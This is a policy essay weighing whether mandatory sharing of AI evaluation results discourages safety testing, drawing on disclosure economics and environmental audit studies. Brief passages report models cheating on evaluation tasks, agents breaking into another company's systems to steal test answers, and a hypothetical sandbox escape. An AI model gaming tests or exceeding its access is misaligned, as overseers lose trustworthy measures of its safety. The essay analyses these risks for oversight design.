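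Staggering the start can show sooner whether forwarding reduces reporting. Half the companies, chosen at random, could have their reports forwarded from January and the other half from July. If near-miss reports drop in January only in the first group, and in July in the second, the forwarding is the likely cause. The companies would know which group they were in, and some would object to going first, but the delay would mean only six months without the second group's reports. If reporting fell, the shared body could tighten the limits on how reports are used and see whether reporting recovered.

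## Whether compulsory sharing of evaluation results discourages testing

If Larch must hand over every test result, it can avoid sharing by not testing its agent. It can't avoid incident reports the same way, because it can't choose to have no incidents. Skipping a test is worse than hiding an incident because it leaves even Larch unaware of the danger.

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for companies that sell products to consumers.

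### A product that may be risky

Suppose a product is worth 100 to buyers if it is safe and 40 if it is risky. The two are equally likely, and neither the company nor its buyers know which it is. A test that costs 15 would determine which it is. Buyers pay what they think the product is worth on average.

If the law requires companies to disclose their test results, buyers know that a company that discloses nothing hasn't tested. They pay it 70, the average of the 100 they would pay after a good result and the 40 they would pay after a bad one. A company that tests is equally likely to get either result, so it also receives 70 on average, but the test costs 15. Because testing leaves a company with 55 instead of 70, no company tests.

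If disclosure is voluntary, a company can withhold a bad result, so buyers may take silence as a sign of risk and pay only 40. A company that tests still earns more, 55 on average, so every company tests.

Now suppose a company can repair a fault for 20, but only after a test has found it. Under compulsory disclosure, a company that tests can always sell for 100. It pays 15 for the test and, half the time, 20 for the repair, which leaves 75 on average. Testing is worthwhile again, as it would be for any repair that cost less than 30.

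| Situation | Earnings without a test | Average earnings with a test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure, no repair possible | 70 | 55 | Nobody tests |
| Voluntary disclosure, no repair possible, buyers distrust silence | 40 | 55 | Everybody tests |
| Compulsory disclosure, repair for 20 | 70 | 75 | Everybody tests |

The voluntary result depends on buyers being suspicious of silence. If no company tested, buyers would have no reason for suspicion and would pay 70. A single company that tested would sell for 100 after a good result and, by keeping quiet, for 70 after a bad one. On average it would keep 70 after paying for the test, the same as it would earn without testing. If the test cost slightly more than 15, an industry that didn't test could stay that way even with voluntary disclosure.

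More testing isn't always better. If nobody can repair the fault, the tests in this example cost each company 15 and make no product safer.

### Three economic models

The paradox in the example comes from *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), which assumed that testing was free and found that a seller will forgo testing and disclosure only if disclosure is mandatory. Under a voluntary rule, a seller can't convince buyers that it hasn't tested, so they suspect it of hiding a bad result. Buyers can believe a seller that says it hasn't tested if the law would have required it to disclose any result.

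Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that can raise the value of something from information that only reveals its value in advance. He concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know.

The repair example shows why. A repair costing 20 turns a product worth 40 into one worth 100, a net gain of 40. Half the products need the repair, so the test adds 20 on average and costs 15. Under compulsory disclosure, the company keeps the difference of 5, so it rightly tests. If the repair cost 40, the test would add only 10, and the company would rightly skip it. Under voluntary disclosure, it would test anyway, because suspicious buyers would pay only 40 for an untested product.

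This favourable result for compulsory disclosure depends on two assumptions: that the seller and buyer start out equally informed, and that the seller has all the bargaining power and so collects the whole benefit of its test.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), companies generally get only part of the benefit of testing. Each company makes a different product, doesn't know how much harm the product will do, and can find out at a cost that varies from company to company. Consumers can't see who has tested. Some companies never test because it would cost them too much, so a company with bad results can pass as one that hasn't tested.

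In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies test more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about a bad result and want to avoid the suspicion that falls on untested products. But consumers then don't learn of the bad results that companies withhold. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society and found no simple condition that determines which. Under compulsory disclosure, if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a company's gain from testing is exactly half of society's gain, so it will skip some tests that are worth running for society.

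AI developers seem to fit this model better than Shavell's earlier one. If a test stops Larch's agent from placing false orders, much of the benefit goes to suppliers who never paid Larch anything.

### Companies that already suspect a fault

Developers usually know more about their models than anyone else, even before a formal test. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) gives the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the foundations and must decide whether to hire a surveyor.

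In the product example, suppose disclosure is compulsory and a repair costs 20. Most companies that skip the test do so only because it would cost them far more than 15, so buyers still pay 70 for an untested product. Two other companies could test for 15. One privately estimates an 80% chance of a fault, and the other estimates 20%.

| Company's private estimate of a fault | Average earnings with a test | Earnings without one | Does it test? | Net value of the test to society |
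|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 70 | No | +17 |
| 20% | 81 | 70 | Yes | −7 |

Worried companies skip valuable tests, while confident companies run wasteful ones. Bar-Gill and Porat reach the same conclusion for repairable faults. This is the most troubling result in the literature for safety, because it suggests that a duty to share would discourage testing where it is most needed.

They still favour compulsory disclosure in their basic model, where only the buyer can repair a fault and must know about it to do so. Voluntary disclosure can do better if the seller can repair the fault before the sale, as an AI developer often can before releasing a model.

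### How AI developers differ from these sellers

In the models, companies run tests to impress buyers. If Larch had to share its results confidentially with an industry-wide body or a regulator, its customers wouldn't see them, so its prices wouldn't change. Larch would instead care about what the body or regulator might do in response.

Suppose a test for dangerous hacking skills costs $1m and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a problem that would otherwise cost Larch $20m. The test saves $2m on average, more than it costs, so Larch runs it. If a regulator would respond to a bad result by delaying the launch, at a cost to Larch of $15m, the average cost of testing rises by $1.5m to $2.5m. Larch would then lose $500,000 on average by testing. If Larch never runs the test, the regulator has no grounds to order a delay that the public might need.

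A competitor can't delay the launch, but it might learn from the results what Larch's next agent can do. A limit on how the results can be used helps more with competitors than with a regulator whose job is to act on bad results.

Developers also need some tests for their own work, such as measuring how often a shopping agent completes an order, and would run them even if they had to share the results. A test of whether the same model could help someone make a weapon has much less commercial value. Customers won't pay much more for a model that is less useful to criminals, so Larch has little to gain from a good result. A duty to share could therefore most easily discourage tests for rare but severe dangers.

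In the models, a company either tests or doesn't, but Larch could also try fewer prompts, stop at the first worrying sign, or call the work informal exploration. An economics article, *Test Design*, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. Larch might prefer a test that records a pass to one that records how close the agent came to failing. The number of tests could then stay the same while each revealed less.

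### Evidence from environmental audits

American factories offer a useful comparison because many of them audit their own compliance with environmental law. These audits are often voluntary, and they can reveal violations that regulators don't know about. By the late 1990s more than 20 states had passed laws to encourage them. Privilege laws typically shield audit documents from courts, regulators and the public. Immunity laws generally waive fines for violations that a company finds in an audit and discloses. If exposure discourages companies from looking for problems, these laws should have led to more audits.

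State environmental audit laws made no visible difference in a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Stoner and Miller (1999) describe the results in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*. Interviewers questioned environmental managers at 988 manufacturing sites in states with an audit law, states with only an agency policy on audits, and states with neither.

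| | Audit law | Agency policy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that audited | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Sites that had audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing sites that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |

Auditing grew slightly less in the states with laws, but the differences were not statistically significant. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about six percentage points. The survey is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but the laws may have had a small one.

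The managers' reasons help explain the result. About 90% said that measuring compliance and finding violations before inspectors did were very important reasons to audit. But in the states with audit laws, 47% of the managers who didn't audit said they were very concerned that agencies might use the reports against them. That is about one in ten of all the sites surveyed in those states.

The survey has weaknesses. Only 41% of the sites responded, and those with something to hide were probably less likely to respond. Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which opposed the laws and paid for the survey, although the agency didn't design the questions or conduct the interviews.

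Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, later found much the same using a different method. They studied a sample of large American companies from the S&P 500, and estimated the decision to audit and compliance with the Clean Air Act together because companies that choose to audit may differ in other ways. The state laws had no statistically significant effect on auditing, but past inspections and the threat of paying to clean up contaminated sites made audits more likely. Facilities that audited were more likely to comply with the Act, but privilege laws were associated with worse compliance.

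Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, reach the opposite conclusion about privilege. They followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. Their explanation is that modest protection encourages audits, while generous protection also weakens the incentive to avoid violations. But they measured pollution and inspections, not audits, so the claim that protection encourages audits is an inference. The two studies may disagree about privilege because toxic emissions and compliance with one air-pollution law are different outcomes.

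The laws may have changed little because they offered incomplete protection. In a 2021 case described in Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits*, a federal court refused to apply Texas's audit privilege to a Clean Air Act lawsuit. Companies may also have had little to fear from audits, since Stoner and Miller say the EPA had rarely used them in enforcement.

Together, these studies give little support to the claim that exposure greatly reduces testing. They are weaker evidence about AI. The states reduced factories' exposure, whereas a duty to hand over results would increase developers' exposure, and the two changes needn't have equal and opposite effects. Also, one of the main reasons factories gave for auditing was that they expected inspectors to find violations anyway. AI developers lack this reason, because they rarely face inspectors who could discover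 a dangerous capability the company hadn't looked for.

For AI, the argument still rests mainly on incentives. Arnold and Llerena reason from how reporting laws work, not from data on how much developers test. Outsiders would find such data hard to collect; Bommasani and colleagues list testing before release among the subjects the public lacks information about. A legislature could ask developers how much staff and computing time they spend on safety tests in the year before a sharing duty begins, and compare later years with that one.

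### Requiring a minimum amount of testing

Arnold and Llerena warn that companies may skip or weaken risk assessments that trigger a duty to report. They propose minimum requirements for those assessments, which would prevent Larch from avoiding bad results by not testing for them.

The economic models support this. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control which risks companies investigate, it should require them to disclose what they find. But regulators don't know enough to have that control. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but not for the toxicity of the smoke.

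A rule for AI agents would have similar gaps. It might require a test on mock shops but not on mock banks. If Larch voluntarily tested its agent on a mock bank, it would have to share the result, while a competitor that skipped the test would have nothing to share. The law could reduce this disadvantage by being more lenient about extra tests. For example, it could require developers to share the results of required tests at once, but give them 90 days to repair any fault found by an extra test before other developers heard about it.

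Bar-Gill and Porat analyse a similar delay, in which a seller can wait until after the sale to disclose what it knows. That rule encourages more testing than requiring disclosure before the sale, but less than voluntary disclosure. For AI, the delay should not apply to a fault that is already endangering people.

### Reporting at fixed intervals

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has argued for periodic reports. According to Arnold and Llerena's account of the argument, periodic reporting saves time and avoids an incentive to rush assessments just before a model's release. It also suits models that a company uses only internally, which have no release date.

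Fixed dates also prevent Larch from avoiding a report by skipping a test, as it could if only bad results triggered reports. Larch has to file every quarter, and the form can require it to list which dangers it tested for, how hard it looked, and which it left untested. If Larch left the space next to "weapons" empty, the shared body would have a reason to ask questions.

The drawback is that urgent findings may be shared late. If Larch discovered the day after filing that its agent could escape from a common type of sandbox, other developers might not hear about it for three months. A scheme therefore needs an exception for urgent findings. The exception brings back some of the incentive not to look for problems, but keeping it narrow limits that effect.

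### Credit for faults that a company discloses

Since the mid-1990s the EPA has reduced penalties for companies that find violations through their own audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. It waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation but can still recover the money a company saved by breaking the law. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify. By early 1999, companies had disclosed violations at more than 1,800 facilities.

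The number is a poor measure of how serious the violations were. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared self-reported violations with those that regulators detected and questioned the EPA's claim of success. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught. Companies tended to use the policy to disclose failures to report rather than more serious emissions or permit violations. An AI scheme could likewise fill up with minor faults that companies lose nothing by admitting.

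Reduced penalties for disclosure may work better when companies expect an inspection. In 1996 an EPA regional office wrote to 22 small steel mills, offered to reduce penalties for violations they disclosed, and announced that it would inspect such mills the following year. Twelve of the mills disclosed violations. However, the pilot was small and had no comparison group, and *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections increased use of the EPA's disclosure policy.

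In the hacking example, credit would have to reduce the $15m cost of the delay. If the regulator cut that cost to $5m by promising to review Larch's repair quickly, the test would again be worth running, with an average gain of $500,000. Larch would still have to make the repair before launch. The findings on sweeping immunity are a reason not to let a company release a dangerous model merely because it admitted the danger.

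### Combining results, and making companies pay for harm

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, so that the government learns about problems without punishing the companies that looked for them. This removes much of the deterrent to testing, but it can also remove the reward for it. In the product example, suppose buyers see only an industry average and pay every company 70. A company that tested its product and repaired the faults would spend 25 on average and receive the same price as a company that did nothing. Companies should therefore stay free to publish good results under their own names. The shared body should still see individual results, so that it knows which developer has a dangerous fault.

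Strict liability, which makes a company pay for any harm its product does, however careful it was, could help too. Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, because consumers who know they will be fully compensated don't need to worry about the risk. The company still wants to test to predict its own costs. For AI, this works only if victims can prove what caused the harm and the developer can afford to pay. It would help with false orders, but a small developer couldn't compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

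### Who controls an outside evaluator's report

When Larch hires an outside evaluator, the contract usually determines who may read the report. Under American copyright law, an independent contractor normally owns what it writes unless it signs the rights away. But an evaluator that has promised to keep its findings secret can't publish its report, even if it owns the copyright.

In research cited by Bar-Gill and Porat, contracts with credit rating agencies guarantee that a company owns any rating it buys and may hide both the rating and the fact that it asked for one. Under similar terms, Larch could commission three evaluations and disclose only the most favorable one.

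Some possible contract terms, with their likely effects, are:

| Term | What the evaluator may do | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full confidentiality | Share nothing without the developer's consent | The developer gives generous access but can bury a bad report |
| Publication after review | Publish once the developer has had 30 days to correct errors and point out secrets | The developer can't veto the conclusions but may choose its evaluators more cautiously |
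| Forwarding | Send the full report to a shared body, which decides what others see | Depends on what the shared body and later recipients can do with it |

Publishing evaluation results can help the whole industry. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Any developer could read that and check its own models for the same behavior. If METR had needed every developer's permission to publish, other developers might never have learned of the problem.

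A law that requires evaluators to forward their findings should state that it overrides confidentiality clauses, because otherwise an evaluator might have to choose between breaking the law and breaking its contract. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

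Compulsory forwarding could change whom developers hire. If the duty covered only outsiders' reports, Larch would have a reason to run its most sensitive tests itself, so the duty should apply to a result no matter who produced it. Larch could still pick a lenient evaluator, supply a weaker version of the model, allow three days instead of three weeks, or ask for the findings by telephone. These are predictions from incentives, but such tactics are easy to guard against. Each report could state which version the evaluator tested, how long it had, which safeguards were on, and which requests the developer refused. A public fund or the shared body could also choose the evaluator, so that the evaluator wouldn't lose its next contract for writing a harsh report.

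Registration would make it harder to hide results. Medical researchers must register many clinical trials before they begin, so that others can notice when results fail to appear. Larch and its evaluator could register the model, the danger and the planned test with the shared body. If no result arrived, the shared body would know that Larch had at least started to look for the danger. The form should take minutes to fill in, since a long one would discourage testing.

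### When shared tests leak into training data

A test set can lose its value once other developers have it. Someone may post the questions online, where they end up in training data, or a developer may train on them deliberately to improve its score. A model trained on them can then give the right answers without the ability or caution that the test should measure.

Suppose Larch shares 200 tasks that check whether an agent stays on a mock website. A competitor's agent would pass 80 of them (40%) without having seen them before. If 50 tasks leak and the agent learns to pass them all, including 30 it would have failed, its score rises to 110 out of 200 (55%), though it is no safer on a website it hasn't seen. In a test of dangerous skills, leaked answers instead make the model look more dangerous than it is. A false pass on a safety test is the worse error, because a developer may release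 the model because of it.

Models can also try to steal test answers. In the July 2026 breach, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking, according to Arnold and Llerena. A shared body that stored every developer's tests and answers in one place would be an attractive target for similar break-ins.

The shared body can reduce these risks by sending developers the results and a description of the method, but not the tasks. Developers that wanted to use the tests would submit their models to the shared body or an outside evaluator. This costs more than sending out a file, and developers would have to trust the tester with unreleased models. If the shared body does distribute tasks, it should keep some similar ones secret. An agent that passes 55% of the distributed tasks but 40% of the secret ones has probably seen some of the answers.

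Leaks may also discourage developers from building tests. If a competitor's carelessness can spoil a $6m test set within months, Larch may not build the next one, even if the others pay their share. This is another reason to make developers share the results of a test but not the test itself.
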